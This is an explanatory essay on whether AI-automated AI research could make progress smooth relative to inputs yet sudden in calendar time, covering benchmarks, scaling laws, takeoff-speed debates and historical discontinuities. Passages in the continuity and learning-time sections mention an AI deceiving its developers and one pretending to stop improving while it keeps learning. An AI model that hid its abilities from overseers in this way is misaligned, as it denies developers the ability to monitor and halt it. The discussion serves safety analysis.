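# Automated machine-learning research and the speed of AI progress: continuous in inputs, discontinuous in time?

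## How AI progress is made and what changes when AI does the research

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of making AI systems more capable. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. Now AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It describes some observers who see the use of AI in AI research as the start of a self-improving loop, and others who compare it to spreadsheets or modern programming languages, which also made researchers faster but led to nothing dramatic.

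### What goes in

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the network gives the right outputs on many examples. Training takes computing power, or "compute", which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

Training compute goes into the model itself. Researchers also need experiment compute for trial runs to find out what works, and companies need inference compute to run finished models for customers and their own staff. All of these uses compete for the same chips.

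The second input is data, which for years mostly meant text from the internet plus worked examples by human experts. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. Research effort can, to some extent, produce more data. In mathematics and programming, companies already rely on the model's own attempts at problems. An automatic check marks which attempts succeeded, and the model learns from the result. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for this kind of training, far more than he could have built by hand.

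The third input is research effort, the useful research work that people and AI systems together do in a given period. It used to be roughly proportional to the number of researchers, and the leading companies employ thousands of them. Chan and colleagues point out that progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers.

### From an idea to a finished model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if it saw easy examples before hard ones. She designs an experiment, an engineer writes the code, and they train two small models, one with the change and one without. They compare the models' errors, then repeat the test at a few larger sizes. Testing every idea at full scale would take too much compute, so they use the trend across these smaller runs to predict whether the gain will hold. If it seems likely to, they add the change to the training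 recipe for the next big model.

The main training run follows and can take three months or more. Next is post-training, a series of shorter rounds that turn a raw text predictor into something that follows instructions, writes working software and solves problems in many steps. Then the company tests the model for capability and danger. Researchers often start using a new model in their own work before the public gets it.

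The long training run limits how fast anyone can repeat this cycle. But a company can improve an existing model several times through post-training alone, and better methods can shorten the run needed to reach a given level of capability.

### How to put a number on capability

Researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. A benchmark is useful for comparing models only for a while, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the maximum.

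Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Every model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$, every benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

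where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Since many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can solve for all the unknowns at once, and two models end up on one scale even if they never sat the same test. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models this way. GPT-4, from March 2023, came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. (The published ECI uses the same method with different units.)

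A single number doesn't show how a model's performance varies across kinds of tasks. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the fit predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

The other common measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours (it usually finishes several times faster than a person) or that it can do any two-hour job. Most of the tasks are well-defined, self-contained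 software tasks that a program can grade.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. Growth has been faster since, and in METR's latest update, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities have become harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Press accounts such as Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) put the new horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. The models did much worse on the update's tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows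 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Two analyses give reasons to treat the time horizon with some care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that thirty-minute tasks are barely harder than two-minute ones. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The commentator Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long.

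Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability score, the ECI. Steady progress on the ECI is therefore exponential progress on METR's scale, so a claim that AI is "growing exponentially" means little unless the scale is specified.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Capability rises when companies use more compute and when researchers find better ways to use it. Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, measures the second effect. If a new method reaches last year's capability with a sixth of the training compute, $A$ has risen sixfold. Effective compute is $A$ multiplied by the training compute, $F$. It is the amount of compute a company would have needed to train an equally capable model with the old methods. A company that uses four times the training compute and methods six times as efficient has 24 times the effective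 compute.

To estimate how fast $A$ grows, Ho and colleagues start from a simple relation between capability and training compute:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here $k$ is the gain from more compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods. The equation is equivalent to $C = k \log(A F)$ with $A = e^{b/k}$, so in this model capability depends only on effective compute, $A F$, and every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of capability.

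Compute and methods improved together, so their contributions are hard to separate. To isolate $k$, Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe and differ only in compute. The average value of $k$ was 0.168. With $k$ fixed, they calculated $b$ for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, every year, which means algorithmic efficiency doubled about every four and a half months.

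By the same arithmetic, better methods account for about 0.30 of the 0.55 units that the best models gained each year. The remaining 0.25 would correspond to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 equals roughly a 500-fold increase in effective compute.

These figures are shaky. The three families gave quite different values of $k$, and the resulting estimates of annual efficiency gains range from no improvement to a factor of 50. A deeper problem is that the model assumes a better method helps equally at every scale. Chan and colleagues offer the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as a counterexample, because it brings large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low. Some of the gains that seem to come from clever research may therefore come from bigger computers. This matters a lot for estimating what researchers,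 human or artificial, could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The idea that machines might take over this work is decades old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built within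 the twentieth century.

The date was wrong, and the argument also doesn't show that each improvement would come sooner than the last. Even if the machine can design a better one, improvements may get harder to find as fast as the number of researchers grows.

Suppose a thousand automated researchers take a year to find an improvement that doubles their number, and each later improvement doubles it again. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, the workforce keeps doubling once a year and progress doesn't speed up. If each takes three times as much work, the second arrives after eighteen months and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as much, the second arrives after nine months and the third in less than seven more, and progress keeps accelerating into the intelligence explosion that Good described.

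Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) that a positive feedback loop produces acceleration only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, likewise treated Good's passage as an open question about the returns on reinvested intelligence. Experience in other fields gives some reason to doubt that progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues note that society has needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Whether AI research follows the same pattern depends on the ratio between growth in effort and growth in difficulty, which people have tried to measure.

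### Why AI research is a special case

An AI system that does AI research produces better AI systems, which then join the research. Most automation doesn't add to the workforce that improves it. A power loom makes cloth, for example, but making more cloth doesn't increase the number of people who can design a better loom.

Weaker loops of this type have existed for decades. Better chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. But people still did much of the work in each cycle, and they did not get faster. As AI takes over more AI research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger part of the process that leads to the next.

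Copying makes the loop stronger. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a human researcher, while a company can run another copy of a model as soon as it has a free chip. Chan and colleagues estimate how many copies OpenAI could run. The company can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, one human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be off by perhaps a factor of ten either way. It assumes that AI systems match human experts and cost no more to run than today's, and that OpenAI gives them every chip it now uses to serve customers. Still, one per cent of the lowest estimate is 20,000 researchers, more than the thousands that leading companies employ.

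That workforce would also grow without new chips, since more efficient software lets the same hardware run more copies. Chan and colleagues expect that, at the present pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops: AI can write better software, design better chips, or build more chips with the help of robots. Hardware improves more slowly than software because a new chip design has to pass through factories that take years to build and equip. A software improvement can reach every running copy of an AI almost at once, which is why most of the debate concerns software. Even with software, the copies would have to wait for experiments and training runs to finish, and some of the work may remain hard to automate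 for a long time.

Suppose every doubling of effective compute brings the same modest gain in capability, roughly as Google DeepMind's safety team assumed in 2025 when it ruled out large jumps relative to inputs. While people do the research, the doublings come at a fairly regular pace. If AI systems do the research and make each doubling arrive sooner than the last, capability will grow by more each month, even though the gain per doubling stays modest. AI progress could then look smooth relative to inputs but sudden in calendar time.

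## What "continuous in inputs but discontinuous in time" means

The claim comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan rests on five assumptions about how AI will develop, and the claim combines two of them.

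Shah and colleagues describe a "potential for accelerating improvement", in which the feedback loop in automated research keeps raising the pace of progress. They don't predict this, but they think it plausible enough to plan for. If it happens, people may have very little calendar time to notice a new problem and decide what to do.

The other assumption, approximate continuity, is that general AI capabilities rise "fairly smoothly and predictably" with compute, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. Shah and colleagues say they do not assume the same about calendar time.

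They discuss the two together in a short passage on automated machine-learning research. Once AI systems reach expert level at this work, progress may speed up a great deal, and if it does, they see "a significant chance" of a large jump with respect to time. But a surge in research effort would cause the speed-up, and research effort is one of the inputs, so approximate continuity would still hold.

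They care about smoothness relative to inputs because they want to test safety methods on today's models and trust the results for somewhat stronger ones. If capability rises smoothly with inputs, they can extrapolate from those results and prepare for the next few steps up in scale instead of for an AI of unlimited ability.

The word "approximate" leaves room for surprises. A model may suddenly improve at a task, provided it doesn't go from complete failure to reliable success in one step. Such surprises must also be rare enough to handle at reasonable expense. And they must be narrow, because a model that suddenly excels at one thing will usually still get stuck on other parts of a real job. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues add that a sufficiently drastic acceleration relative to inputs would also count as a jump, since it would have much the same consequences.

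### Jumps, kinks and steep rises

People use "discontinuous" for at least three different things in this debate.

In a jump, capability has one value just before some moment and a much higher value just after it, with nothing in between. Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, draws a jump next to a very steep but continuous slope that looks the same from a distance. The difference matters to Kulveit because a slope includes systems of intermediate capability. One of them might be an AI that has started to deceive its developers but is still bad at it. The developers could catch that system, learn from it and show other people the evidence. With a jump there is no such system, and methods that worked on the weaker AI may fail on the stronger one without warning.

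Real data never show a perfect jump, so researchers need a rule for what counts as a discontinuity. The research group AI Impacts measures an advance by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represents. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) gives the example of computer chess, where ratings in 2007 jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology.

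A kink is a sudden change in slope. When water is rising steadily in a bath and someone opens a second tap, the level starts to rise faster, but it doesn't jump.

A curve can have no jumps or kinks and still climb faster than anyone can respond. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to Mount Everest, where neighbouring points differ in height by almost nothing but skiing down would still be dangerous. Whether a curve is too steep depends partly on how long the observer takes to react.

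AI Impacts treats an intelligence explosion as a steep rise in which each step would be only a little faster than the last, but growth could become fast enough to be "much like a discontinuity from our perspective". It doubted that this would happen, because positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate everything else.

In these terms, "jump with respect to time" is loose wording, because a surge in research effort changes how fast capability rises rather than raising it instantly. The argument supports a kink if automation arrives abruptly and a steep rise if it arrives gradually, and either would be a problem for anyone slow to respond.

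### How effort turns into pace

Let $C$ be capability and $E$ the total research effort spent so far. The chain rule from calculus splits the pace of progress in two:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{dC}{dE} \times \frac{dE}{dt}$$

Capability gained per month equals capability gained per unit of effort times the effort supplied per month. Approximate continuity means that capability gained per unit of effort should not jump or rise sharply. Improvement could still accelerate over time, because the supply of effort may jump or rise sharply.

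Suppose each unit of effort raises capability by 1 point, and people supply 1 unit a month. Capability then rises 12 points in a year. If AI systems raise the supply to 10 units a month, the next 12 points take 1.2 months, or about five weeks.

| Months since the start | Effort spent so far | Capability gained so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12.6 | 18 | 18 |
| 13.2 | 24 | 24 |

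Capability rises in a straight line with effort, so a chart of the two doesn't show when the AI systems arrived. When capability is plotted against time, the line has a kink at month 12, where it becomes ten times as steep, but no jump. Capability rises by about a thirtieth of a point on the last day before the switch and by about a third of a point on the first day after it.

The faster rate makes it harder to respond in time. If a safety team needs three months to notice a new ability, test it and act, capability rises 3 points in that time before the switch and 30 points after it. The change can also look like a jump if it is measured too rarely. An analyst who checks only once a year would record 120 points in the second year, which is ten years of progress at the old rate, and might well report a large discontinuity where weekly data would show only the kink.

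The kink comes from assuming that automation arrives all at once. If the supply of effort instead grows tenfold over a year at a steady percentage rate, capability rises by 1.1 points in the first month, 9.1 in the last, and 47 over the whole year. That curve has no kink, and by the end it is almost as steep as the curve for sudden automation.

The example also assumes that the yield stays at 1 point per unit, although improvements may get harder to find, a possibility Good left out of his argument. Progress also depends on compute and data, so ten times the research effort with the same chips might produce much less than ten times the pace.

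If the yield does hold, though, a straight line against effort puts no limit on the pace in time. Let the supply of effort be proportional to capability, as it might be if AI systems did all the research. Capability then grows exponentially with time. Let the supply grow with the square of capability, and the equations send capability to infinity at a finite date. Against effort, both histories are the same straight line. (The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth to infinity would also require each trip round the feedback loop to take less and less time, down towards zero.)

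### Whether AI's own work counts as an input

The straight line depends on counting the AI systems' work as effort, as Shah and colleagues do. Someone else might count only human labour and compute, because these are what a company pays for and what a government can see.

On that accounting, 12 points took 12 units of human labour before the switch, and the next 12 points take 1.2 units with the same people and the same chips. The chart of capability against human labour now has the same kink as the chart against time. An acceleration that drastic relative to the inputs could well count as a jump under the rule in the footnote, and approximate continuity would then be false. A reader of Kulveit's essay made a similar point about compute. Once an AI can improve itself, its power might shoot up while compute stays constant, and a chart against compute would show a discontinuity because it leaves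 out the variable along which the change is smooth.

Whether progress counts as continuous in inputs can therefore depend on which inputs are counted. Counting AI work makes more sense for understanding what causes progress, since an experiment is equally informative whoever ran it. But it risks circular reasoning. If a surge in capability is itself taken as proof that research effort surged, no evidence could count against the assumption that progress is continuous in inputs.

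Testing the claim that progress is continuous in inputs requires a measure of research effort that doesn't depend on the capability it produced. Candidates include hours of AI work and the number of experiments completed. Raw hours aren't enough, because an hour of a better model's work is worth more. Analysts could adjust for quality, but the natural measure of quality is how good the model is at research, which is close to the capability that effort is supposed to explain. They could reduce this circularity by fixing the rule for measuring effort in advance. For example, they could value an hour of AI work by how long skilled people would need for the same tasks, estimate the relation between effort and capability from the years when people did most of the research, and then check whether it still holds. If capability rose much faster than that relation predicted, progress would not have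 been approximately continuous in inputs.

Google DeepMind's plan needs this kind of measurement anyway. Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's co-authors, told Filan in a 2025 podcast interview (*Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*) that the approach relies on "very careful measurement of the R&D capabilities of the models".

Even when work done by AI counts as an input, the assumption rules out jumps in capability relative to inputs. Yudkowsky had argued that cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and unknown unknowns could make AI progress explosive. Cycles and recursion feed the results of research back into the supply of effort, and Shah and colleagues agree that these could drastically speed up progress over time. But if a single insight made every model far better overnight, capability would jump while effort barely changed, and the jump would appear on both charts, against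 time and against inputs. Based on how capability has scaled so far, Shah and colleagues expect all five factors to contribute to progress but none to cause jumps relative to inputs.

### Releases and unreleased models

People outside an AI company see its progress in steps, one per model release. In the example, a company that releases a model every six months improves by 6 points with each release. If it keeps to that schedule after the speed-up, each step grows to 60 points. To keep the steps at 6 points, it would have to release a model every 18 days.

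The research itself also advances in steps. A better training recipe improves nothing until someone has trained a model with it. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The feedback grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap, and these steps are often too short to notice. A step in AI research can take months or years. Ord worries that larger gains per release would leave society no chance to learn from the ill effects of models of intermediate power.

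The underlying capability grew gradually across most of these steps. The model improved bit by bit during training, and the company's engineers probably tried several versions that nobody else saw. An analyst with access to those versions could fill in the levels between the steps. Everyone else still faces a jump. A bank defending against AI-assisted fraud has to deal with the model criminals can use today, even though its abilities developed gradually.

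Unreleased models cause a further problem. If a company keeps its best system for its own research, an outsider's chart will show the wrong capability on the vertical axis and, because the hidden model is also doing research, the wrong effort on the horizontal axis. These errors won't generally cancel. Shah and colleagues also rely on users to find abilities that a company's own tests have missed, but an unreleased model has no outside users.

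Sparse data can create an apparent jump even when nobody is hiding anything. Shah and colleagues point out that a smooth trend can look like a sudden leap when there are only five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute. Developers can fix this by training more models in between, or by testing one model at many stages of its training.

AI Impacts excludes any measure that starts at zero, such as the number of scooters of a new brand, because its definition counts the step from zero to one as infinitely many years of progress. "The first AI that can run a research project unaided" has the same problem, since it arrives on a particular day however gradually the ability grew. AI Impacts instead looks for a broader and older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. If the first step was important, it should show up there too.

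### Changing the scale

Capability has no natural unit, so the shape of a progress chart depends on the unit chosen. Ord uses chess as an example. Players' Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. By the usual convention, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 40 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Ord doubts that either description is clearly the right one.

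The same change can be applied to the 12-point example. Suppose each extra point of capability doubles some other score, which starts at 1. After the first year the score is 4,096, and five weeks later it is almost 17 million. The first unit of effort added 1 to the score and the last added more than 8 million. Plotted against effort, the straight line has become a steeply rising curve, although the events are the same as before. This curve looks a lot like the drastic acceleration relative to inputs that approximate continuity excludes.

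Approximate continuity therefore has a definite meaning only once a scale is specified. Shah and colleagues mostly have in mind scores on broad benchmarks or combinations of many benchmarks.

A true jump or a kink is still there after taking logarithms. The pace at the kink again changes by a factor of ten, because the doubling score doubles every month before the switch and every three days after it. The choice of scale can change whether progress at other times looks steady, accelerating or slowing down, and how large one gain looks next to another. It doesn't change dates. If seven weeks pass between the first model that can do one named task and the first that can do a harder one, the interval is seven weeks on every scale. For anyone who cares about reaction time, such intervals are more useful than the shape of a curve.

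The choice of scale can even create an infinity. Ord imagines measuring an AI system by its mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. The system improves from failing on one task in a hundred to one in a thousand, then one in ten thousand, and finally stops failing. Its mean time between failures has become infinite, but its success rate has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where the early equations gave an infinite value that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates. Taking logarithms can't remove such an infinity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit, but switching to a measure with an upper limit, such as success rate, can.

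METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would show only that an AI is perfectly reliable at tasks like those in METR's set. It could still lack other abilities, such as learning continually from experience, and other systems could be much more capable. A curve that bends towards the vertical on METR's chart is therefore weak evidence that AI capabilities in general are about to rise as steeply.

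### Slow takeoff, measured by the calendar

For years, AI safety researchers argued about much the same issue under the name "takeoff speeds", where "takeoff" is the transition from AI of roughly present ability to AI that transforms the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Paul Christiano (2018) offered a testable definition, under which takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. In the wording that AI Impacts quotes, the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins, and similarly an eight-year doubling must come before a two-year one.

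"Slow" here still means much faster growth than today's. At recent growth rates, the world economy takes more than twenty years to double, while doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. Christiano expected a world in which "everything is already going crazy" before the most powerful systems arrived.

His main argument was that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually comes first. He thought that a worse version of human-level AI would have almost as big an impact as the real thing. By the same reasoning, he expected someone to build an AI that improves itself slowly before anyone built one that does so quickly. In the 12-point example, AI systems that add 1 unit of effort a month would come before systems that add 9, which would smooth the kink into a curve.

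Christiano saw nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern, because a bomb that falls just short of a chain reaction is nearly useless. The best opposing argument he knew was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, who are close relatives with enormously different achievements. If AI passed through a chimpanzee stage, it might be of little use until shortly before it was extremely powerful. Christiano thought the analogy was weak because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, whereas AI developers will select their systems for usefulness at every stage.

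His definition has its own problem with scales, because it measures AI by its effect on the whole economy. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. Suppose AI drives 1% of the economy and that part quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total growth would be 6% in the first year, then 14%, 42% and 113%. The first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. If the AI part triples every year instead, the takeoff just about counts as slow. Yet in each case the AI part grows at a constant percentage rate.

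A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would give people at least some years of obvious upheaval in which to prepare. Approximate continuity does not guarantee that warning, because it could hold even if the economy went from ordinary growth to doubling within months, as long as research effort had also surged. So the fact that Google DeepMind's researchers expect continuous progress does not mean there will be plenty of time to prepare.

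### Learning time and who controls it

Kulveit came closer to the later claim by separating continuity in real time from continuity in "learning time", which counts the learning a system has done. His example is AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two DeepMind programs for playing board games. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. On a calendar, the arrival of these programs looks like a leap. Replace the calendar with something like the learning effort spent, and the leap is much less pronounced. (AI Impacts considered AlphaZero too, as a possible jump in the ability to play several games with one system, but had not checked whether anyone had previously tried to improve that measure.)

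A commenter asked Kulveit whether continuity matters in practice if an AI goes from the intelligence of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours, and what anyone could do in that time. Kulveit replied that a system that learns so fast probably has slightly weaker predecessors, and that the world would already look different because of them. He added that the developer controls the learning and can pause the training run halfway through the rise in capability, however fast that rise is, provided the developer's monitoring is fast enough.

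In the second answer, continuity in inputs is useful because the company that supplies the compute and effort can reduce them, spreading a steep rise over more calendar time. Governments, rival companies and the public don't have that control unless someone gives it to them. But another commenter objected that a deceptive AI might pretend to have stopped improving at about human level while it kept learning, so the developer wouldn't know when to stop.

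Filan pointed out to Albanie that learning from a test takes calendar time when people do it, because somebody has to run the test, think about the result and build a fix. Albanie replied that the checks would come closer together as progress sped up. In the 12-point example, a check after every 3 points would come every three months at first and every nine days after the switch. Filan asked what happens when even Google DeepMind's staff can't work out new safety measures in time. Albanie said AI systems would then have to do much of the safety work, and progress would have to stop if the company couldn't be confident enough in that arrangement.

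Shah and colleagues expect AI help with safety work to soften the problem. They write that a leap in calendar time would look closer to the trend if plotted against the cognitive labour spent on analysing and preparing for it. But that is true only if safety work speeds up too. If AI makes capability research ten times faster and safety research stays at its old pace, each unit of safety work has to deal with ten times as much new capability. Approximate continuity doesn't guarantee the extra safety work. The company has to decide to fund it or slow down, and the commenter who proposed the 24-hour scenario expected competition to rule out a pause even if the whole rise took a year or two.

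## Does AI capability rise smoothly with compute and research effort?

Shah and colleagues give four reasons for assuming approximate continuity, meaning no large jumps in general capability relative to its inputs. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. AI's general capability, as measured by broad benchmarks, hasn't jumped. Individual skills sometimes appear abruptly, but performance on a task almost never goes from guessing to above 90% in one step up in scale. And the proposed mechanisms for future jumps seem unlikely. Most of their evidence dates from before 2025, and newer work supports some of these claims better than others.

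### Jumps in other technologies

Shah and colleagues expect thousands of researchers to split a large problem into many small ones. If every part is necessary, the other parts still limit overall progress after a breakthrough on one. If the parts can replace each other, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, which are unlikely to jump at the same time.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) provides a historical check. It selected technologies that looked likely to contain jumps and used historical data to calculate how many years early each new level arrived. Suppose a measure was at 600 five years ago, was rising by 2 a year, and is now at 800. It has made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in 5 years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

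AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of more than ten years, and fifteen had one of more than a hundred. Since some of the data were sparse or erratic, the researchers also judged which jumps clearly broke with the past. Ten events passed that test with jumps of more than a century. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses what may have caused them. Six of the ten were:

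| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steamship Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 | An engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ship |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft reached the necessary range |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and huge spending |
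| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets reached the necessary range |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

The other four were an Egyptian pyramid, a second telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War.

About a third of the trends contained a jump of this kind. The share among technologies in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. Jumps were most common in features of single products, such as the size of a ship, where one determined builder can set a record. The two AI trends in the study were fairly smooth. Chess ratings never jumped by more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the deep-learning boom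 in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

This supports Shah and colleagues only indirectly, because the study measured progress over time and their assumption is about inputs. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so nuclear weapons might look less abrupt if progress were plotted against spending. They would still be a jump, since no amount of money spent on chemical explosives would have produced the same energy. The size of a jump also depends on which curve researchers use to extend the past trend. The Great Eastern was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date.

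Grace also found that 15 of the 38 trends sharply changed pace at some point, and that in 14 of those a change of pace coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. A jump in AI capability may therefore be a sign that faster progress will follow.

### Scaling laws

The most direct evidence that AI improves smoothly with inputs comes from scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, datasets and compute grow, over six orders of magnitude. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the usual form, which in slightly different letters is

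$$L(p,d) = L_0 + \frac{a}{p^{u}} + \frac{b}{d^{v}}$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), $d$ is the amount of data, $L_0$ is a floor that no model can beat, and the other letters are constants. Training compute is proportional to $p$ times $d$. If a developer splits it between the two in the best way, the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute, with exponent $uv/(u+v)$. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured that exponent as 0.093 for small models. Ten times the compute then removes about 19% of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes 19% of what is left.

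This smoothness depends on careful work by researchers. Lourie and colleagues trained small models with many different combinations of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how much to adjust the model at each step. When they tried only 4 combinations at each scale, they could see no scaling law. A rough law appeared with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. In the smallest models, with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million.

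A scaling law describes well-tuned models, so a developer who suddenly finds much better settings may see a jump in performance that has little to do with compute. Forecasts from scaling laws are also less reliable than the smooth curves make them look, because small errors in the fit grow as researchers extend the curve.

### From loss to abilities

Low loss matters only because of what it lets a model do. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in small models and present in large ones, so extrapolating from the small models' results would not predict them. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy per token rises from 80% to 90% and then 99%, its share of right answers rises from 11% to 35% and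 then 90%, assuming independent errors. A score that gives partial credit would show a much steadier improvement.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but they can still be dangerous. A ten-step cyberattack fails if any step fails, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. Shah and colleagues concede this, and add that researchers may recognise the smoother measure only after a jump has surprised them.

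Average performance across many tasks can be easier to predict than performance on individual tasks. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a large model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the same study, looking at 46 tasks individually. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, rose and fell, or improved suddenly. The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. For example, a test of common-sense questions gave an erratic curve in one group's work and a clean one in another's.

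Both results can be true, because if 46 skills each switched on at an unpredictable point, each would move the average by only about two points, and the average could still look smooth. A smooth average is therefore good evidence about general capability but poor evidence about any particular dangerous skill.

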